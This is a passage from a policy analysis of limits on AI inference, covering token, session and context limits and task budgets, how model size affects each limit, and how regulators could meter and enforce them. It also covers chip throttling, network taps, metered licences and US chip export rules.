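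Another gap is that Aguirre doesn't count models that developers train and then reject "on the basis of human judgment". Applied to answers, this exception would let an operator run 20 attempts, have a person choose the best, and report only one. If a program made the same choice, all 20 would count. The computation and the result are the same either way, so a task budget would have to drop the exception and count every candidate attempt.

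A regulator could also drop the reset. The count would continue through every human edit, and when a project reached ten million tokens, a named person would have to approve the next ten million. This is close to the metered licences that Aguirre proposes for chips, except that the allowance would belong to a project rather than a chip. The budget would no longer be a hard ceiling, because a careless or eager manager could approve every request. But whoever approved the hundredth instalment would know that the project had already used almost a billion tokens.

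## What happens to each limit when the operator changes the model size?

A manager who approves another ten million tokens can't tell from that number how much computation the project will use. Ten million tokens take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP on a model with 10^10 active parameters, and a hundred times as much on one with 10^12. None of the limits discussed so far fixes the model's size, so each gives the operator a reason to change it.

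### The size each limit favours

If we ignore attention, the formula F = n × r × (2N + aL) means that a FLOP/s cap permits roughly F / 2N tokens per second. At 10^20 FLOP/s, an operator gets 5 × 10^7 tokens per second from a model with 10^12 active parameters and 5 × 10^9 from one with 10^10. The cap therefore favours smaller models, which developers already have a reason to prefer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that developers who count the computation for running a model as well as for training it do better to train a smaller model on more data.

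An aggregate token limit has the opposite effect. Generating a million tokens per second takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s with the smaller model and 2 × 10^18 with the larger one, so the operator can use 100 times as much computation for each permitted token by switching to the larger model. The operator has to pay for that computation, so it will switch only if the limit is tight enough to make better tokens worth the extra cost.

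A limit on each stream's tokens per second also removes the small model's speed advantage. Erdil cites top speeds of about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips in 2024. Under a limit of 100 tokens per second, both models could write at the same rate.

A session limit restricts neither speed nor model size, so the operator wants to maximize both. At Erdil's speeds, one session of the 8B model writes 2.7 times as many tokens as one of the 70B model, but the 70B model performs 3.3 times as many operations per second. The larger model probably gets more done on hard tasks and less on easy ones. Memory use gives the operator little reason to avoid the larger model. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that doubling the number of parameters in the Qwen3 family makes the KV cache only 1.18 times as large. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter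 model needs 3.5 GB of cache and the 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 GB.

Context limits favour larger models for a different reason. A model doesn't need information in its context if it learned that information in training. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters. An operator who can't fit a reference library into the context can use a larger model that learned more of it in training. This doesn't help with a customer's private files unless the operator trains the model on them.

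Task budgets work like the corresponding rate limits. A token budget favours larger models, while a FLOP budget favours smaller ones, as long as they can do the task. For example, a budget of 2 × 10^18 FLOP allows a million tokens from a model with 10^12 active parameters, or 100 million from a model with 10^10.

| Limit | Effect of 100 times as many active parameters | Size favoured |
|---|---|---|
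| FLOP/s | A hundredth of the tokens per second | Smaller |
| Aggregate tokens per second | 100 times the computation per token | Larger |
| Tokens per second in each stream | 100 times the computation per token, if the hardware keeps up | Larger |
| Sessions | More computation per session, but slower output | Usually larger |
| Context length | More computation for the same text, and usually more stored knowledge | Larger, especially in total parameters |
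| Task budget in tokens | 100 times the computation per task | Larger |
| Task budget in FLOP | A hundredth of the tokens per task | Smaller |

Because token limits and FLOP limits push in opposite directions, a regulator might consider using both.

### Many attempts with a small model

Switching to a smaller model under a FLOP cap helps only if the extra tokens make up for the model's weaknesses. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave Llama 3 8B and 70B the same amount of computation, which allowed the 8B model about nine attempts for each attempt by the 70B model. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The 8B model always solved more of the competition math problems in MATH, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice for the programming problems in CodeContests.

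Later work was less favourable to small models because it also counted the time that chips spend reading memory. Every attempt needs its own KV cache, and a small model's cache is large relative to its weights. Sadhukhan and colleagues converted memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME, a mathematics competition. The 14-billion-parameter model beat those with 4 and 8 billion even at low budgets. They conclude that an operator should increase the model to about 14 billion parameters before adding longer reasoning or more attempts. When they counted FLOP alone, each model size was the best choice at some budget.

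*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) also included memory transfers when comparing Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It tested several ways to use additional computation, including voting among several answers and debates between copies of a model, and found that a single pass of the larger model can be more efficient than heavy use of the smaller one. In *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026), small models that reasoned at length took longer and were less accurate than larger models that answered briefly.

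The 2024 comparison applies to a FLOP/s cap that counts operations performed, because the time a chip spends waiting for memory doesn't use up the allowance. The later results are the better guide if the cap counts the chips' peak capacity, since waiting then does use up the allowance. A cap on operations performed therefore pushes operators towards small models more strongly than a cap on capacity does, although operators still have to pay for chips that are waiting.

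### How many tokens each size needs

Under a token limit, a large model has a further advantage if it needs fewer tokens for the same task. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and settings on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science. The table below shows how many correct answers an operator would get from a million output tokens or from 10^17 FLOP, based on the results for four Qwen3.5 models. The FLOP figures assume two operations per active parameter and leave out attention.

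| Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Correct (%) | Tokens per question | Correct answers per million tokens | Correct answers per 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 21.5 | 116,222 | 2 | 10 |
| 35 | 3 | 46.0 | 43,364 | 11 | 177 |
| 122 | 10 | 53.5 | 23,554 | 23 | 114 |
| 397 | 17 | 67.5 | 26,178 | 26 | 76 |

An operator limited by tokens would choose the largest model. An operator limited by FLOP would choose the model with the fewest active parameters, which gives more than twice as many correct answers as the largest for the same computation. The 9-billion-parameter model does worst under either limit because it generates so many tokens and so few correct answers.

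These figures exaggerate the differences, because Du and colleagues selected questions on which the number of tokens varied widely between models. The figures also give every correct answer equal weight. If an operator needs the answer to one of the hardest questions, a model that can't answer it is useless, however many easier questions it gets right.

Training also affects how many tokens a model uses, sometimes more than size does. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 70B wrote far more than Llama 8B to reach the same answer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 6,155 and 3,573 tokens on mathematics problems, and the version that wrote less was more accurate. Du and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty for long answers that was strictest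 on easy questions. Its answers became 43 percent shorter and slightly more accurate. An operator under a token limit could try this kind of training first, since it is probably cheaper than moving to a much larger model.

### Why price doesn't reveal size

Frontier developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders often use prices as a clue to their models' size. OpenAI sells Astra as its expensive model and Sol as a cheaper one. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on an index of many benchmarks and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

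If Sol is much smaller than Astra, an operator under a FLOP/s cap could have switched from Astra to Sol in November and run far more sessions with no loss on this index. Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did, but that could reflect a smaller model, cheaper hardware, a lower profit margin or several of these. OpenAI also halved Sol's price between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and nobody outside the company knows whether the model shrank.

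Cost per task is an even less reliable guide to size when comparing models from different companies. Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop, costs $0.59 per task on the same index and scores 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.15 and scores 28. If cost per task were proportional to size, Luna would be about a quarter the size of Inkling 2 Mini.

### Total and active parameters

Even if a developer publishes every detail of a mixture-of-experts model, the model still has more than one size, because it uses only a few of its many groups of weights, called experts, for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the weights take up and roughly how much knowledge the model can store. The number of active parameters, those used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic that token requires.

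A law that limited "parameters" would have to specify whether it meant active or total parameters. If it limited active parameters, a developer could add experts, which makes the model more knowledgeable without much more arithmetic per token. A limit on total parameters would push developers towards dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In the table, a limit on total parameters would favour the 9-billion-parameter model over the 35-billion-parameter one, although the larger model takes only an eighth of the computation per question and gets twice as many answers right.

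For their charts, Du and colleagues measure model size as the square root of total parameters times active parameters, a compromise between the two counts. By that measure, the two models are almost equal, at 9 billion and about 10 billion. This is convenient for a chart, but a legal threshold based on it would treat two very different models alike.

Looped models complicate this further because they run some layers more than once per token. Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token. Thinking Machines lists 26.4 billion total parameters, 3.4 billion active parameters and 5.4 billion "weight activations", which count a weight each time the model uses it. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of weight activations. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) calls the 5.4 billion "active parameters"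 and says each text token uses 3.1 billion unique weights. A developer facing a limit could choose whichever definition gave the lowest number, unless the law required counting repeated passes.

Looping also adds computation per token without making the model larger. Thinking Machines tested a research version with a variable number of loops. Without written reasoning, it could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes. Under a token limit, an operator could therefore get part of the benefit of a larger model from the same weights.

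Inkling 2 Mini scores the same on Artificial Analysis' index as Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model. Inkling uses about 38 percent more output tokens, but Qwen uses an estimated 2.8 times as much computation. (Multiplying the published active parameters by the output tokens gives a factor of 3.6, so the 2.8 estimate may include something else, such as input.) A token limit would therefore favour Qwen, unlike a FLOP/s cap, which would favour Inkling.

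### Distillation

A rule based on size also weakens as developers learn to make small models more capable. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a law forbids companies to sell access to models with more than 10^10 active parameters. A developer could still use an internal model with 10^12 active parameters to write ten billion tokens of worked solutions, train a small model on them, and sell access only to the small model. Writing the solutions would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 200 seconds on a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s.

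Extending the law to internal models would stop this developer, but another developer could train on solutions from a large model abroad. Ord expects the method to work best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the solutions before the developer trains on them. He suggests that in other fields a model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best.

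A distilled model can't learn everything from the larger one because it has less room for facts. Thinking Machines makes up for this in Inkling 2 Mini with search and other tools. An operator can do the same, although the search results would count towards a limit on context length.

Distillation also makes it hard to choose a size below which models are safe to ignore. The 14-billion-parameter threshold that Sadhukhan and colleagues found for Qwen3 fell to 7 billion in a family of models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1. The two families differ in other ways, so distillation may not fully explain the drop. But a regulator who had written the 14-billion threshold into law would already have needed to revise it.

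### Weighting tokens by size

If a token limit counts tokens from large and small models equally, the operator can get more computation out of it by switching to a larger model. The obvious fix is to weight each token by the model's active parameters. A token from a model with 10^12 active parameters would then use up as much of the allowance as 100 tokens from a model with 10^10.

Suppose an operator runs several models, and model i has N_i active parameters and processes t_i tokens per second. The weighted rate is

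W = N_1 × t_1 + N_2 × t_2 + …

Each active parameter takes part in two operations per token, so the models together perform about 2W operations per second, plus those for attention. A limit of 5 × 10^19 on W is therefore approximately a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Artificial Analysis already uses active parameters times tokens as a proxy for computation. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common billing unit called the Reference Inference Unit, also estimates the computation for reading input as twice the active parameters per token, plus attention.

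The weighted limit therefore has the same gaps as the compute cap. It would hardly slow a single session, it would restrict less each year as methods improved, and it would favour small models that do nearly as well as large ones.

The weighted limit is weaker than a FLOP/s cap in one respect, because it doesn't count the computation for attention. With a context of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3 70B performs about 3.5 times as many operations per token as its parameters alone imply. Adding the term aL for each token would fix this but would also reproduce the original formula for F.

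Weighting each stream's token rate by the model's active parameters would at least restrict single sessions. But a limit that let a model with 10^11 active parameters generate 100 tokens per second would let one with 10^10 generate 1,000. An operator who wanted speed would use the smaller model, and the limit would no longer keep AI close to the speeds people are used to.

A regulator could try weighting each token by a factor that grows more slowly than model size, such as the square root of the active parameters. A token from a model 100 times as large would then count as ten tokens, compared with one under a plain token limit and about 100 under a FLOP cap. Ideally, the weight would match the value of the extra size, so that operators gained nothing by switching models. But that value depends on the task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the small model did better on MATH at equal FLOP, so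 a neutral weight for that task would have to grow more slowly than size. The large model usually did better on CodeContests, so the weight would have to grow faster than size.

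## How could an outsider measure and enforce these limits?

To weight tokens by model size, a regulator needs the token count and the number of active parameters, and only the operator knows either for certain. Willing operators could start reporting token counts almost immediately, because providers already count tokens to bill their customers. But the regulator would need independent checks, because an operator could report false figures. Some of the four limits are much easier to check than others.

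### What providers already record

Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026. All four keep a usage record for each request. Anthropic's record lists input tokens, output tokens, reasoning tokens, and tokens the server wrote to or read from a cache.

All four providers also limit how much each customer can use. Anthropic's limits ranged from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute on the lowest of its four standard tiers to 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute on the highest. OpenAI sets separate limits for each organisation and model, both per minute and per day. At all four, a customer who exceeds a limit gets an error message and has to try again later. A regulator could tighten these limits by ordering providers to change the numbers, which would require no new infrastructure.

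Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term (two to three years away), in need of research, and speculative. Ansari rates token accounting, rate limiting, and the separate accounting of cached and reasoning tokens as currently deployable. This rating means only that a major provider already runs the technology commercially, since Ansari assesses resistance to cheating separately. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

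Today's rate limits don't match any of the four limits exactly. They cap each customer's total usage over a minute or a day, so they don't restrict the speed of a single stream. They restrict concurrency only indirectly. By Little's law, a limit of 4,000 requests per minute allows an average of 2,000 open sessions if each request takes 30 seconds, but 40,000 if each takes ten minutes.

If providers added the times of the first and last output token to their usage records, a regulator could calculate three of the four quantities. Dividing the number of output tokens by the time between the first and last gives the average stream rate. Counting overlapping requests gives the concurrency, but misses agents that are waiting for a tool between requests. Adding up input, cached and output tokens gives the context length. For a task budget, each record would also need a label linking it to the other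 requests for the same task, which the operator or its customer would have to supply.

This difference also matters for privacy, because the first three checks need only numbers and times, while an inspector may have to read two requests to find out whether they belong to one task. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

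### Does a token measure work?

An accurate token count measures how fast text appears, but an aggregate limit or a task budget is usually meant to limit how much work the chips do. Even an accurate count is a poor measure of that work, and Aun and colleagues have proved that no meter can entirely solve the problem.

Their theorem concerns meters that assign a number to each request. Ideally, such a meter would have three properties:

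- The number for a group of requests is the sum of the numbers for each request.
- The number for a request doesn't depend on what other customers are doing at the time.
- The total is exactly proportional to the resources that the requests used.

No meter can have all three if the server batches requests. The proof compares two ways of serving the same n requests, each generating T tokens. Let W be the bytes of weights that the chips read at each decode step and K the bytes in one session's KV cache. If the server runs all the requests in one batch, it reads the weights and each cache once per step, for a total of T(W + nK) bytes. If it runs them one after another, it reads nT(W + K) bytes, which is more whenever n is greater than one.

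The requests are identical in both cases, so each gets the same number in both (second property) and the totals are equal (first property). The third property then implies that both cases use the same resources, but they don't.

The difference can be large. Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, and its cache for 10,000 tokens of context takes up 3.3 gigabytes. To produce one token for each of 32 sessions of that length, the chips read about 245 gigabytes if the sessions share a batch and nearly 4,600 if each runs separately. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a single graphics card, Aun and colleagues calculate that an output token costs 22.5 times as much when a request runs alone as when it shares a batch with 69 others. The factor ranges from 10 to 48 under other settings.

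This matters less to a regulator who counts operations than to one who measures chip time or energy. The theorem relies on requests sharing the work of reading the weights. They don't share arithmetic, since each token takes 2N + aL operations regardless of how many other sessions are in the batch. A per-request count of operations performed can therefore have all three properties, so the theorem doesn't prevent a regulator from setting a task budget in FLOP. But it does rule out an exact per-request meter of chip time or energy, which a regulator would need to divide a cap on capacity among tasks or customers.

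Aun and colleagues accept an approximate meter instead, which measures work in Reference Inference Units (RIUs). One RIU is the work of generating one token with Llama 3.1 8B at a context of 2,048 tokens in a batch of 32. Published coefficients for each model convert its input and output tokens into RIUs, and the operator later corrects the bill for the actual batch sizes.

They tested this in a simulation with five types of customer and four models, calibrated on three graphics cards at a Malaysian university. For each customer, they divided the share of the bill by the share of processor time used. The mispricing factor is the highest of these ratios divided by the lowest:

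| Meter | Mispricing factor |
|---|---|
| All input and output tokens count equally | 7.36 |
| Each model's list prices | 5.05 |
| Reference Inference Units | 2.39 |
| Reference Inference Units, corrected for batch size | 1.06 |

With a flat token count, one customer paid more than seven times as much as another for the same processor time. A flat token cap meant to limit processor time would be equally uneven. The correction almost eliminates the error, but it requires a record of how many requests shared each batch, which only the operator's serving software can provide. Aun and colleagues put a second meter inside that software and compare its readings with the token counter's. Since the operator controls both meters, agreement between them proves little to an outsider.

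### The same text in different languages

Each model's tokeniser splits text into tokens, and some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content. Aun and colleagues compared 16 tokenisers on 1,012 sentences translated into 18 languages. Malay needed 1.22 to 1.62 times as many tokens as English. Tamil needed 1.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser and 7.65 times as many with Llama 3's.

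A limit of 100 tokens per second would therefore slow a Tamil speaker to the equivalent of 13 English tokens per second on Llama 3, or 68 on Gemma 3. On Llama 3, a context limit of 200,000 tokens would allow only as much Tamil as 26,000 tokens of English. Token counts vary much less for programming code. The highest count for the same code was at most 21 percent above the lowest.

A regulator could limit content instead of tokens, for example by measuring every text by the length of its English translation. That would treat speakers of different languages equally, but the limit would no longer reflect computation. Aun and colleagues calculate that a meter based only on content must be wrong by at least 14 percent for some model in Malay, and by at least 68 percent in Tamil. This error hardly matters for a stream limit meant to let people read along, because readers care about content. Tokens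 are the better unit for limiting computation, even though they treat some languages unfairly.

### Undercounting

Researchers have mostly studied how to catch providers that report too many tokens, because customers pay for each one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. Customers can't check the count themselves because they see only the text, which a model can split into tokens in several ways. In the test, an auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's next-token probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and compares the estimate with the reported number. The auditor combines the evidence across answers and accuses the provider if that evidence becomes strong enough.

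In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, with a less than 5 percent chance of accusing an honest one. But the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the developer of a private model would probably share these only if the law required it.

Under a legal cap, the operator instead gains by reporting too few tokens, but this test checks only for too many. An auditor could check for undercounts in the same way, but only in answers the auditor has seen, not in requests the operator leaves out of its reports. Customers would have little reason to complain, since they benefit from the extra service. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits can fail when they rely on the provider's own evidence, and calls for evidence the provider doesn't control.

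Billing records are one partial check. A provider that charges by the token and underreports usage to the regulator would also have to falsify its accounts. At $4 per million input tokens, hiding a trillion of them would leave $4 million in unexplained revenue. The check doesn't work for a company's own projects, such as the first Fermat run, because nobody pays for those tokens.

### Trusted hardware and metered licences

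*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence that don't require trusting the operator's reports. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until research has advanced considerably. They designed the scheme for operators that use thousands of chips for months, but many of the sessions and tasks that a regulator might want to limit are much smaller.

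The most informative security feature is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of exactly which software it is running. If that software includes a token counter, the regulator can trust the count without having to trust the operator. The serving software handles every token, so the signed record could cover the stream rate and context length of every session on the machine. A regulator could also check concurrency by combining records from all of an operator's machines. For a task budget, the records could show how many tokens each run used, but not which runs belonged to the same task.

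Ansari rates this approach as near-term. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support it, but none of the four providers offers it for hosted models. Baker and colleagues add that a government might not trust chips from a rival country's suppliers, and that operators may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes metered licences that would enforce a limit directly. A "governor", which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, would have to sign a new licence each time a chip used up its allowance. Several governors could share control, so that a new licence needs signatures from, say, three out of five. If each allowance is small, the governor can shut a system down by not renewing its licence.

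The effect of a licence depends heavily on the unit of its allowance. An H100 working at its peak of about 10^15 operations per second would use up a licence for 10^20 FLOP in 28 hours. When it decodes a single session, it runs at about a third of one percent of its peak, so the same licence would last almost a year. A licence in hours of operation would run out equally fast in both cases. A licence in tokens would need trusted software on the chip to count them.

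A licence restricts the total over a period, whatever the unit. It doesn't show how fast any one stream was, how many sessions ran at once or how much context they used. It is most like a task budget, but it applies to a chip, which may work on hundreds of tasks in a day.

### Network taps

Data enters and leaves a data centre through cables, which an inspector can monitor without opening a chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that computes hashes of all traffic in both directions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector.

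The number of random checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Random checks therefore suit limits on an operator's total output, where significant cheating involves many records. But if a forbidden project accounts for one record in a million, the same number of checks has only a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

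Storage could be a burden. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a provider sends each output token to the customer in its own message, with about 200 bytes of formatting. A cluster that generates 5 × 10^8 tokens per second, which Aguirre's cap would allow for a model with 10^11 active parameters, would send 100 gigabytes per second. The operator would have to keep 8.6 petabytes for each day that the inspector might ask about. This is a worst case, since providers can put several tokens in one message.

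A tap at the boundary could verify how much text customers send and receive, how many of their requests are open at once, and roughly how fast they receive text. The device alters the timing of messages to remove hidden signals, but the average speed over several seconds should still be accurate enough. The tap can't detect text that stays inside the data centre, including hidden reasoning, messages between agents and files that an agent saves for later. A thousand agents could work there for a month and send out one short report. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device doesn't directly prevent hidden work and only makes it hard to get the results out unnoticed. They are also studying taps on the cables between the chips, which would reveal more.

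### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could also limit how much data the cables can carry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors, who wouldn't need to see any code.

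Such a link separates inference from large training runs, but it is a crude limit on tokens. Sankaralingam's group of 128 chips could produce up to 114,000 tokens per second. Sending them with 200 bytes of formatting each takes about 23 megabytes per second. Sending them without formatting, at 17 bits each, takes about a quarter of a megabyte per second, so a link just fast enough for the formatted tokens would let through more than 90 times as many unformatted ones.

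Limits on links between chips can also slow individual sessions, because fast services divide a model among many chips. *Keep the Future Human* suggests enforcing a speed limit by giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. If an H100 could connect to only three others, the four would need almost 11 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 70B, so ordinary decoding couldn't exceed 94 tokens per second. A model with 8 billion parameters could run several times faster on the same four chips. Newer chips with faster memory would raise both speeds, so the regulator would have to revise the list with every generation of hardware.

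### Chips that can slow down on command

A regulator could also require chips with a built-in mechanism for slowing them down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma and Forzani, part of a team at Princeton, tested several designs on a simulated Nvidia A100. Most of them restrict the L2 cache, fast memory that all the chip's processors share. The table shows how much the main matrix calculations slow down when each design cuts the resource it restricts to an eighth of the normal level or, in the first row, makes the delay eight times as long as normal.

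| What the chip restricts | Speed lost in prefill (%) | Speed lost in decode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache latency | 3 | 80 |
| L2 cache size | 80 | 3 |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66 | 19 |
| Bandwidth of each processor's own shared memory | 63 | 17 |

A longer delay slows decode because the processors have little arithmetic to do while they wait for data, but it hardly affects prefill, where they have plenty of other work. A regulator could therefore reduce how fast a model writes text to a fifth of its normal speed and leave how fast it reads text almost unchanged. Estimates for three whole models followed the same pattern. The added circuits are tiny, and the restrictions slow most other kinds of software far less than they slow decode.

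This brake slows a service without measuring anything. At its strongest setting, it would cut a service to about a fifth of its normal speed, so one that normally writes 750 tokens per second would drop to about 150, and one that writes 50 would drop to 10. To hold every stream to the same legal limit, the regulator would still need to measure each service's speed reliably.

The delay also matters less in larger batches. Once a batch reaches somewhere between 500 and 1,000 sessions, the other restrictions slow the chip more than the delay does. Attention, the part of decode that uses earlier text, is also much less sensitive to the delay. It is a small part of decode at the contexts of about 2,000 tokens that Ma and Forzani simulated, but it grows with context length, so the delay might slow an agent with a very long context less.

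An operator could respond by switching to a smaller model. Ma and Forzani call this "precisely the intended effect", because they want to make a dangerous system less capable in an emergency. But switching would be a loophole if the regulator only wanted to keep AI from working too quickly.

### Matching checks to limits

The table summarises what each check could establish if it worked as designed.

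| Check | Tokens per second | Sessions | Context length | Task budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Yes, with records from all machines | Yes | Each run, but not which runs belong together |
| Network tap at the boundary | Only text that leaves | Only outside customers | Only text sent from outside | No, unless inspectors re-run the work |
| Limits on links between chips | Rough ceiling | No | No | No |
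| Metered licence | Average total, if it counts tokens | No | No | Total per chip |
| Added cache latency | Slows output but doesn't measure it | No | No | No |

Only trusted hardware could verify the first three limits inside a company, and no technical check could verify a task budget by itself. An inspector may not be able to tell from a log whether 60 mathematical statements are one project or 60, but the researchers who assigned the work know. Whistleblowers and interviews could therefore matter more for task budgets, and for limits on sessions per project, than for the other limits. Baker and colleagues note that neither method needs new technology, though both depend on how loyal staff are to their employer.

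Existing verification plans don't focus on these four limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Five sets include limits on bandwidth or latency, three include licences that chips can check offline, and two include limits on a chip's FLOP/s or numerical precision. None of the categories in the comparison is a limit on tokens, sessions or context length.

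### Hidden chips

All these checks assume that the regulator knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

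This is a bigger problem for the four limits than for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes about 100,000 H100s to break. Even with a hundredfold allowance for reading input, the first Fermat run would have needed only about 130 H100s at peak speed. In practice it might take several hundred, which is still far too few for a satellite to find. A single session that exceeds a limit of 100 tokens per second needs only a few chips. If operators can hide so few chips, a regulator can enforce these limits only at declared facilities.

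The hardest case is a government that runs its own models. Ansari assessed the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a highly capable state that operates the system itself, none is adequate and only three are partly effective: trusted hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and rate limiting. A state might be able to compromise the keys behind the first two.

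Ansari considers rate limiting partly effective because a state would still have to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This seems to overstate its effectiveness, because a state that wants AI for its own research or cyber operations doesn't need to sell anything, and it would set its own rate limits on its own machines.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, provided that governments agree to admit each other's inspectors. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with today's technology, and such access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. Monitoring all the inference a country performs would still be difficult. Their most promising idea is to use strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, and then watch that data centre closely.

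That idea doesn't work for open-weight models, since anyone can already download the weights. Ansari points out that when someone runs such a model on a home computer, no provider records usage or enforces a rate limit, and suggests regulating the hardware instead. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and a law that covered them would apply to hardware in millions of homes. Without such a law, only the home computer's hardware limits the model's speed, number of sessions and context length.

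## What happened when chip export rules limited one quantity at a time?

No government has yet limited tokens per second, concurrent sessions or context length. But since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of AI chips, mainly to China, based on selected specifications. Nvidia has twice redesigned its chips to comply with these rules, each time reducing only the specifications they limited.

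### Slower links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds at once. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Later rules call this measure total processing performance (TPP). An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, but its TPP stays the same, which avoids the ambiguity about precision in Biden's executive order.

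The other threshold covered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts it at 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, excluding connections to volatile memory. The rule therefore did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory.

About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with links at 400 instead of 900. Both kept the full arithmetic performance of the original chips. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence because its links were slow enough.

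Slow links between chips mostly matter when many chips work on one model, as in training, and software can partly make up for them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them.

### Fewer operations, faster memory

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the threshold for links and used TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip fell into the most restricted category if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. According to Export Compliance Daily, a second category covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The bureau wanted to cover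 chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

Density matters because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 could avoid both categories only if its die area was large relative to its TPP.

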